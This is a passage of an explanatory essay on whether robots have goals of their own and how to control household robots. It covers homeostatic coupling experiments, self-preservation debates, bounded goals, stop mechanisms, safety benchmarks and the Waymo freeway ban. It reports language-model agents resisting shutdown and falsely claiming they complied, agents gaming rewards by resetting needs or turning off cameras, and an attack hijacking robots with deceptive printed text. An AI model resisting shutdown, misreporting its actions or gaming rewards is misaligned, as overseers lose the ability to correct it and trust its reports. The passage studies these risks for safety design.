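An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Suppose the Possessor is full and the Partner is hungry. If the Possessor eats, the Partner stays hungry and adds 1.5 to the Possessor's 0.05, for a total of 1.55 on the next step. If the Possessor passes the food, it has a 10 percent chance of going hungry, which raises its own expected drive to about 0.35, but the Partner now adds only 0.03. This total is lower, about 0.37, so the Possessor should pass. If the total left out the Partner's drive, passing would bring only the risk, and the Possessor should always eat.

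The trained agents behaved accordingly. Without coupling, the Possessor rarely passed food and episodes stayed short, whether or not it could see the Partner's energy level. With coupling, both agents usually stayed fed. A coupled Possessor that couldn't see the Partner's energy level passed food very often as a precaution, while one that could see it passed food mainly when the Partner was hungry. The same pattern appeared in a corridor where the Possessor had to carry food to a trapped Partner, and in an open field where either agent could have an accident and lie helpless until the other fed it.

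In these experiments the simulator gave the Possessor direct access to the Partner's energy level. In a follow-up, Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, made it infer the level from an outward "expression", a list of five numbers that each agent's state produced automatically. The Possessor learned a decoder by matching its own expressions to its own energy, then applied it to the Partner. These are the average numbers of steps the pair survived in the corridor, over 20 runs:

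| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Not coupled, sees the expression | 356 | 368 |
| Not coupled, sees the decoded state | 342 | 295 |
| Coupled, sees neither | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupled, sees the expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Coupled, sees the decoded state | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and gets no food starves after about 333 steps, so the uncoupled Possessors gave it almost no help. With a trained decoder, the gap between coupled and uncoupled pairs was at least three times the uncertainty in the averages. Coupling still seemed to help even with an untrained decoder, whose readings were close to meaningless, and Yoshida and Man couldn't fully explain why. But the averages for those coupled pairs were uncertain by about 800 steps, which is roughly the size of the gap for two of the three coupled Possessors.

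The decoder works because both agents express hunger in the same way. But a household robot can't learn what a worried face looks like from its own low battery, so it would have to learn about human distress from people.

### Needs, or ties to someone else's needs?

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the first of these studies as the most direct support for their account of care. Every Possessor in the study had needs, but only those whose designers had put the Partner's needs into their reward helped. This supports the claim that coupling produces helping, but counts against the claim that having needs produces it.

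The experiments included some of the interdependence that is supposed to lead from self-interest to care. If the Partner starved, the episode ended for the Possessor too, yet the uncoupled Possessors still let it starve. A defender can fairly reply that the reward gave the Possessors little incentive to prevent this. A well-fed agent has almost no drive left to reduce, so it loses almost nothing when an episode ends early. An agent that maximised empowerment over a long horizon would lose much more, but the experiments included no such agent. The step from self-interest to care therefore remains largely untested.

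Christov-Moore and colleagues also mention a simulated agent that seeks as much variety as possible in its future actions and states. When its representation included the states of a pet, the agent gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move around more, although nobody had told it to care about the pet. The variety it was seeking now covered the pet as well, which looks like another form of coupling.

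Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the food-sharing game with a hand-written controller whose every step can be traced. In a one-step version, the agent switched from eating to passing once its partner's shortage counted about 0.91 times as much as its own. In a corridor, a coupled agent fetched food and handed it over on the ninth step, which raised the partner's final energy from 0.02 to 0.27 and lowered its own from 0.745 to 0.605. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal cut the coupling or fed the agent the wrong partner's signal.

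In this design, an uncoupled agent could not have helped out of concern for its partner, because nothing about the partner can affect the agent's score. Sanyal accepts this and doesn't rule out that observation could lead to helping in a richer system. More surprisingly, when moving and staying alive used more energy, no tested strength of coupling rescued the partner in the time available, so a robot can be coupled to someone and still fail to help them because its own upkeep takes too much energy.

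One could also remove the Possessor's own need from its drive, leaving only D_partner. It would then pass food whenever the Partner was hungry, but it would starve within a few dozen steps and stop helping. A sensible version would therefore eat in order to keep helping, and its need for food would be instrumental, like the fungus eater's. In these experiments, care depends on the tie to the other agent's needs, and the agent's own final need competes with it.

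### Whether the hardware has to be mortal

All of these agents are programs, and the philosopher Alex Kiefer, a co-author of the embodiment paper, doubts that ordinary programs can have needs. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) uses "deep alignment" to mean alignment in the structure of motivation, deep enough to justify confidence that a machine values anything.

Kiefer thinks that whether a system has desires depends on its hardware. A digital computer holds each transistor at 0 or 1 and suppresses the small random fluctuations in between, so the same program can run on any number of machines. In a living body, such fluctuations help produce its behaviour. What the body has learned can't be separated from its physical state and is lost when the body dies. Computer scientists call this *mortal computation*, and Kiefer argues that only systems of this kind have desires.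 On this view, giving the delivery robot a homeostatic reward copies the constraints on an animal's behaviour but not what generates it.

According to Kiefer, this lack explains why artificial agents exploit their rewards, as when a cleaning robot turns off its camera so that it registers no mess. But people have living bodies and still take drugs that produce pleasure without the achievements that usually bring it, so mortal hardware doesn't seem to prevent that kind of shortcut.

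Mortality doesn't determine what a system values, since a wasp and a nurse are both mortal but don't share the same values. Kiefer grants that machines with real motivation could be self-interested, but thinks people could then try to pass on their values to them as they do with children, which would make no sense with a machine that can't value anything. Kiefer also denies that agency is fundamentally a drive to preserve a narrowly defined self whatever the consequences. These points may show that deep alignment is possible, but they don't show that it is likely. A household that wants its robot to bring the medicine may reasonably care more about whether it does so than about whether it has real desires.

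### Machines with nothing of their own to protect

Stuart Russell recommends the opposite design. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and which is uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. Such a machine would not value its own existence for its own sake, though it might still protect itself because its owner would rather not pay for repairs. Russell objects to adding any separate preference for survival because that incentive would not be fully aligned with human well-being. In the off-switch game, this means keeping the bonus for staying on at zero.

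*Existential Indifference* (2026) goes further and argues that a superintelligence can be aligned only if it has no interest in self-preservation. This would remove the selfish motive for deceiving people, instead of relying on catching the deception afterwards. The paper suggests that today's models learned self-preservation mostly from human writing. If so, training on different data could remove it. That would address imitated self-preservation, but not a robot that keeps itself running because it still has a parcel to deliver.

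Systems without designed needs already sometimes resist being shut down or changed. *SurvAIval* (2026) tested 15 language-model agents in situations where the people they worked for needed an outcome that involved shutting down, replacing, restricting or retraining the agent. The agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the shutdown or change in 26 percent of episodes. In 43 percent of those cases, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation, but the log showed that it had never taken the step it promised or claimed to have taken.

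In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go beyond removing self-interest and propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions with calibrated uncertainty but pursues no goals in the world. It couldn't replace the delivery robot, which has to act, but it could estimate how likely a planned action is to cause harm and block those that are too risky. A robot supervised this way wouldn't need to feel anyone's pain, though the household would depend heavily on the accuracy of the estimates.

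Needs could also be bad for the machine. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, because a conscious machine might suffer and people could copy it in vast numbers. *Artificial consciousness* notes that he and others have discussed whether a machine could be conscious without suffering, perhaps in something like a meditative state. Such a machine would fit Damasio's proposal poorly if the robot's distress is what moves it to help.

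The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people should not build robots they would owe anything to. She has recommended backing up what a robot learns, so that nobody feels obliged to rescue the robot from a fire. Kiefer's mortal hardware would make that backup impossible. If the hardware also gave the robot a real stake in what happens to it, a family that left it in the garage with a flat battery might be mistreating it.

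*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes a related conflict. To flourish, a rational agent plausibly needs some control over its own goals, resources and sense of worth, but standard approaches to safety put all of these under human control. Giving a robot interests and then overriding them whenever they are inconvenient creates a moral problem that the present delivery robot doesn't pose. The food-sharing agents suggest a way to avoid this problem, since a designer can tie a robot's reward to people's distress without making anything bad for the robot.

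### Goals that can be satisfied

One compromise is to give a robot goals that work like needs, without requiring that anything be at stake for it. An animal wants enough food rather than as much as possible, and overeating harms it. In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) argues that AI systems should have several goals of this kind, each with a target range and a penalty for falling below or exceeding it. Plenty of one good shouldn't make up for a shortage of another, just as drinking doesn't cure hunger. A robot that has reached all its targets has little to gain from extreme measures and can stop. Pihlakas built simple simulated worlds to test whether agents behave this way, including ones where they must balance food against drink or leave some for others.

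*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested a text version of a need on two language models that are now several generations old, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to consume, which raised a level that also moved up or down at random. The model earned a small reward for consuming and lost ten times the distance from the target whenever the level strayed too far. Both models handled one such level well. With two independent levels, they often kept both under control for dozens of steps, then began to raise one without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini ended with a level 10,978 above its target of 100. Near the end, it was adding more than 300 units per step, which earned a reward of the same size but brought a penalty of over 100,000 each time.

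The rewards didn't favour this behaviour, so the result isn't evidence against bounded goals themselves. It does show that a system given a bounded goal in a prompt may not keep to it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent moves or falling back on a habit of maximising. They report patterns and examples but no overall failure rates, and newer models might do much better.

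A bounded goal can also lead to unlimited effort. A robot whose goal is to keep its charge between 40 and 80 percent can always make success slightly more certain by hoarding spare batteries or guarding the socket. Pihlakas proposes applying diminishing returns to such means as well, so that a tenth spare battery adds almost no value. Designers would have to do this for every means the robot might discover.

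The toughest test so far gave agents a way to satisfy their needs without doing anything useful. Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world, as reported in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. Besides the reward for finishing, each agent had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Some agents also had a button that reset all three needs to zero. Agents solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it.

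The agents failed at the task even though completing it would have earned them more reward. Rewards for relieving a need can't add up to more than the drive at the start, which was 0.75, however often the agent pressed the button. An agent that pressed it once or twice and then walked to the goal could earn at least 1.46 in total, while the trained agents earned about 0.7. They had not learned the task, and their choices remained close to random. A likely reason is that an agent with no unmet needs gets no reward for the early steps, such as picking up the key, that lead to the goal.

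In the setting where Metoyer varied the penalty for pressing the button, a penalty of 0.01 per press fixed the problem in only 3 of 20 runs, but a penalty of 0.1 fixed it in all 20. That is encouraging for designers who know which action to penalize. But a delivery robot whose reward depended on the household's distress might find several ways to avoid detecting it, such as turning its camera away or staying out of the room where someone is crying. Yoshida and Man's agents had no way to look away from a hungry partner.

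## Controlling a physical robot when its goals are uncertain

People who buy, sell or license robots have to decide how to control them before philosophers agree on whether robots have goals of their own. Some safety measures don't depend on the answer. For example, a switch that cuts power to the motors works equally well whether the robot is pursuing its assigned errand or a goal it picked up in training, as long as it is safe to cut the power.

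### Stopping is an action too

Pressing an off switch helps very little after a robot has injured someone. If a robot knocks a pan of boiling water off the stove, the water can burn someone before anyone reaches the switch, and people can't undo a burn the way they can often restore a deleted file from a copy.

Stopping can also cause harm. A humanoid that loses power while standing falls over, perhaps onto a child it stopped to avoid. A driverless car that halts in a freeway lane becomes an obstacle for everyone behind it. The delivery robot is on wheels and won't fall, but it could stop across the only exit during a fire.

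Engineers distinguish an *emergency stop*, which a person triggers, from a *protective stop*, which a sensor or safety controller triggers, for instance when someone steps into the robot's path. The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways for a machine to stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.
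- Category 2 brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 0 suits the delivery robot if its brakes clamp shut whenever the power fails. For a humanoid, it would be better to sit down before its power is cut, which is category 1, but its joints and balance software must keep working for the second or two this takes. Its emergency stop therefore relies on some of the software that may have gone wrong. Designers can reduce this problem by keeping the balance controller separate from the planner and using a preset sitting routine.

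Halting may also leave a hazard in place. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) notes that safeguards that only block actions abort the task and struggle when a danger develops during ordinary housework. For example, if oil starts to smoke on the hob, turning off the heat is more useful than freezing.

How the switch is connected also matters. A planner can't rewrite a circuit that runs straight from a button to the motors, so a hardwired switch would defeat any resistance that works through software. But a mobile robot could still drive away from the person reaching for the switch. A remote stop would help, especially if the robot also stops whenever it loses the signal.

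### What standards and law require

ISO, the international standards body, published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the installation around it, including spaces that people and robots share. In the same year, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, then a working draft, a separate standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Neither standard is meant for homes. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, fits household robots better.

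The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, includes requirements for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, meaning roughly that they change as they learn. Their control systems must not take them beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. If a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, such as detecting people, an independent body must assess it. These rules apply whatever the source of a machine's goals, so a robot that left its permitted area would break them whether it was pursuing a misgeneralised goal or trying to survive.

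Safety functions also have to be extremely reliable. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, hope that AI systems will eventually meet standards such as ISO 13849-1, which grades safety controls by how often they fail dangerously. Performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A planner that makes one safety-critical judgement a day and gets 99 percent of them right will fail about once every 2,400 hours, more than 400 times the allowed rate.

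### A layer that the model can't change

For this reason, engineers put a much simpler controller between the learned model and the motors. One rule it could enforce is that the robot must always be able to stop before it reaches the nearest obstacle:

vT + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Here v is the robot's speed, T is its reaction time, a is how hard it can brake, and d is the distance to the obstacle. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.45 metres to stop. If the obstacle is exactly that far away and the planner requests 2 metres per second, the controller allows only 1, regardless of the reason for the request.

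People move as well, so the rule needs another term for someone walking toward the robot at speed w:

vT + v²/(2a) + w(T + v/a) ≤ d

At a brisk walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the required distance rises to 1.57 metres. If the robot took a second to react, it would need 3.65 metres, which would make the robot useless in most homes. A large model may be too slow for this job. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind's planner, misjudges when an event happens in a video by 0.96 seconds on average. This gives some idea of the scale, though it isn't a reaction time.

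Limits on speed and force also make collisions less harmful. A 40-kilogram robot has 20 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second and only 5 at half that speed. Slashdot's *Google's DeepMind Unveils Safer Robot Advances With 'Robot Constitution'* describes robots that had a physical kill switch and stopped automatically when the force on their joints passed a threshold. Their language model was also prompted with a "constitution", a set of instructions to avoid tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects. The force threshold worked even if the model didn't follow those instructions.

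*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that any safety guarantee state its assumptions about sensing, the model of the system, and feasibility. Even the simple stopping rule works only if the robot's sensor detects glass doors, its brakes work as well on wet tiles as the formula assumes, and the robot has enough room to stop when an obstacle appears. If a toddler runs out 20 centimetres in front of the robot, no speed it chooses at that point will satisfy the rule.

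Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. Layering works best when the holes are in different places. If three safeguards each miss one hazard in ten and their misses are independent, one hazard in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same hazards, one in ten does. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes three safety gates for robots controlled by large models. The gates and the planner share one safety policy, which keeps them consistent but could leave them all with the same gap. A limit on force is valuable partly because it applies even to hazards that nobody listed.

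That independence also helps against attackers. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an attack that hijacks robots by placing deceptive text where their cameras will see it. A printed sign might send the delivery robot into the wrong room, but it couldn't make the robot exceed a speed limit that a separate controller enforces.

### Testing a model's judgement about danger

Limits on a robot's speed and force won't stop it from serving peanuts to a guest with a nut allergy. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) gives avoiding this mistake and keeping soft toys off hot stoves as examples of *semantic safety*, which covers common-sense constraints too numerous to list in full. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a benchmark called ASIMOV to test whether models respect such constraints.

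Jindal and colleagues based the second version largely on real injury reports from American hospitals. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury, judge its severity, and say how a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would change the risk. Other tests use generated videos of accidents, or pictures in which the model must point only to objects that a particular robot can handle safely. These are some results for leading models from September 2025:

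| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury in a written scene | 92.3% correct on average |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | 74% correct at best |
| Judge how severe an injury would be after the action | 66% correct at best |
| Point only to objects that fit the robot's limits | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models recognised danger much better than they judged what to do about it, and a robot needs both abilities. The 74 percent is less impressive than it looks, because always answering that the action makes no difference would have scored 38 percent. The models did worse on video than on text, and GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 points lower. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse than large ones. Extra training can help a good deal. A Gemini robotics model whose extra training included just 200 examples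 of physical constraints had the lowest violation rate of all the models tested.

These models are now several generations old, but newer ones also make mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues tested six current models as robot controllers, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Robots that usually complete their tasks can still be unsafe. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites tests in which robot policies that succeeded at more than 90 percent of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28 percent of episodes.

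Google DeepMind introduced another version, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether an agent refuses tasks that break its operating limits, triggers protective stops, avoids giving the movement model tasks it probably can't do, and asks people for help when instructions are unclear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls ER 2 the company's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and detecting people nearby. Hansen and Xu add that after ER 2 stops for a person, it resumes work only when the area is clear. But Google DeepMind warned that a similar feature in the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It is sensible to let the model stop the robot early and gently, with a simpler controller to stop it if the model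 doesn't.

*ARC* (2026) argues that passing ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but doesn't establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site. A robot that is safe in a warehouse may not be safe in a kitchen with a gas hob and a toddler. Too much caution can also cause problems, because a household that gets a call every ten minutes will probably start approving everything. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests whether models know when to continue, change their behaviour or call a person, and reports that improvements came with more handovers in situations the robot could have recovered from.

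### Waymo on the freeway

In November 2026, some driverless cars behaved in ways that looked defiant. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared clip of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back freeway traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety".

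A human driver who tried to get around the police would probably know he was disobeying them, but the car may not have represented the situation that way. It had a route to complete, and its software may have classified the patrol cars as slow vehicles, which drivers are normally free to overtake. A car that fails to recognise a row of cones as a closure will likewise follow its route through it. An assigned goal and a misread scene are therefore enough to produce this behaviour, although that doesn't prove they caused it here.

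The cars' logs could help identify the cause. If a car never identified the closure, its perception failed. If it identified the closure or the police order but gave more weight to finishing its trip, the fault lay in its priorities, which engineers may have set or training may have produced. Only much stranger behavior, such as evading the police with no passenger and no destination, would suggest that a car had its own interest in getting through, and the reported incidents include nothing like that.

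The regulator could act without knowing the cause. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas. Taking the cars off freeways, where they had failed, would reduce the risk whether the trouble lay in their perception, their priorities or something else.

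The restriction is compatible with a good overall record. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that the cars kept running on city streets, and that Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. In the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But an average can hide a rare situation that the cars handle badly. Three of them drove into the same closure, and cars running the same software may all make the same mistake.

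### Telling a model to accept shutdown

Developers can also try to shape the model itself. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which applies to the company's in-house models, according to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026). The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026). Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a 37-page document meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond.

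The rule about failing a task addresses the best-supported explanation of the shutdown experiments, that models resisted because they hadn't finished. The rule would help less against a preference that training produced by accident, because a model can learn to recite a rule without learning to prioritize it. Developers would have to test whether the robot follows the rule, preferably while it is in the middle of a job.

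A physical robot also needs a more precise shutdown rule. If it is holding a pan of hot soup when someone tells it to shut down, it should put the pan down first. But a robot that is allowed to make things safe first could use that as an excuse to keep working. Engineers could avoid this by giving it a fixed routine and a time limit, such as five seconds to lower whatever it is holding. A separate controller would then cut the power, and the planner could not extend the limit.

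### Where the four views recommend different things

The four views on robot goals support the same stops and limits, but they differ on which design choices need special care. Someone who thinks that needs create goals should worry about a robot with a strong drive to protect its battery. On the self-maintenance view, that drive is ordinary engineering, and building robots that renew their own parts is the greater concern. On the learning view, updates are more worrying than either, because each round of training could produce a new goal.

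Designers needn't decide between the views when a precaution has little downside. A simple charging rule can keep a delivery robot running about as well as a powerful drive would, so designers lose little by leaving the drive out. Preventing a household robot from learning has a greater downside, because the family would be left with a robot that never becomes familiar with the house. A reasonable compromise is to let it learn routes and object locations, keep its priorities fixed, and retest it after each update.

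The table infers what each view would recommend. None of its original proponents drew up such a list.

| Measure | Needs | Self-maintenance | Ascription | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired stop and limits on speed and force | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests in unfamiliar situations | Yes, especially with a low battery or damage | Yes, to find design faults | Yes, because behaviour is the main evidence of goals | Yes, and again after every round of training |
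| Learning in the home | Allow if the robot's needs stay fixed | Allow, but watch for self-sustaining habits | Allow while behaviour stays predictable | Restrict, because new goals may form |
| A strong drive to protect battery and body | Avoid or cap, because it may create a stake | Treat as ordinary engineering | Judge by its effect on behaviour | Check which other goals grow out of it |
| Parts that repair and rebuild one another | Take care, because the robot may have more to lose | Require special approval | No special rule | No special rule |
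| Considering the robot's interests before wiping it | Perhaps, if it regulates a vulnerable body | Only if it maintains itself | Having goals doesn't settle this | Having learned goals doesn't settle this |
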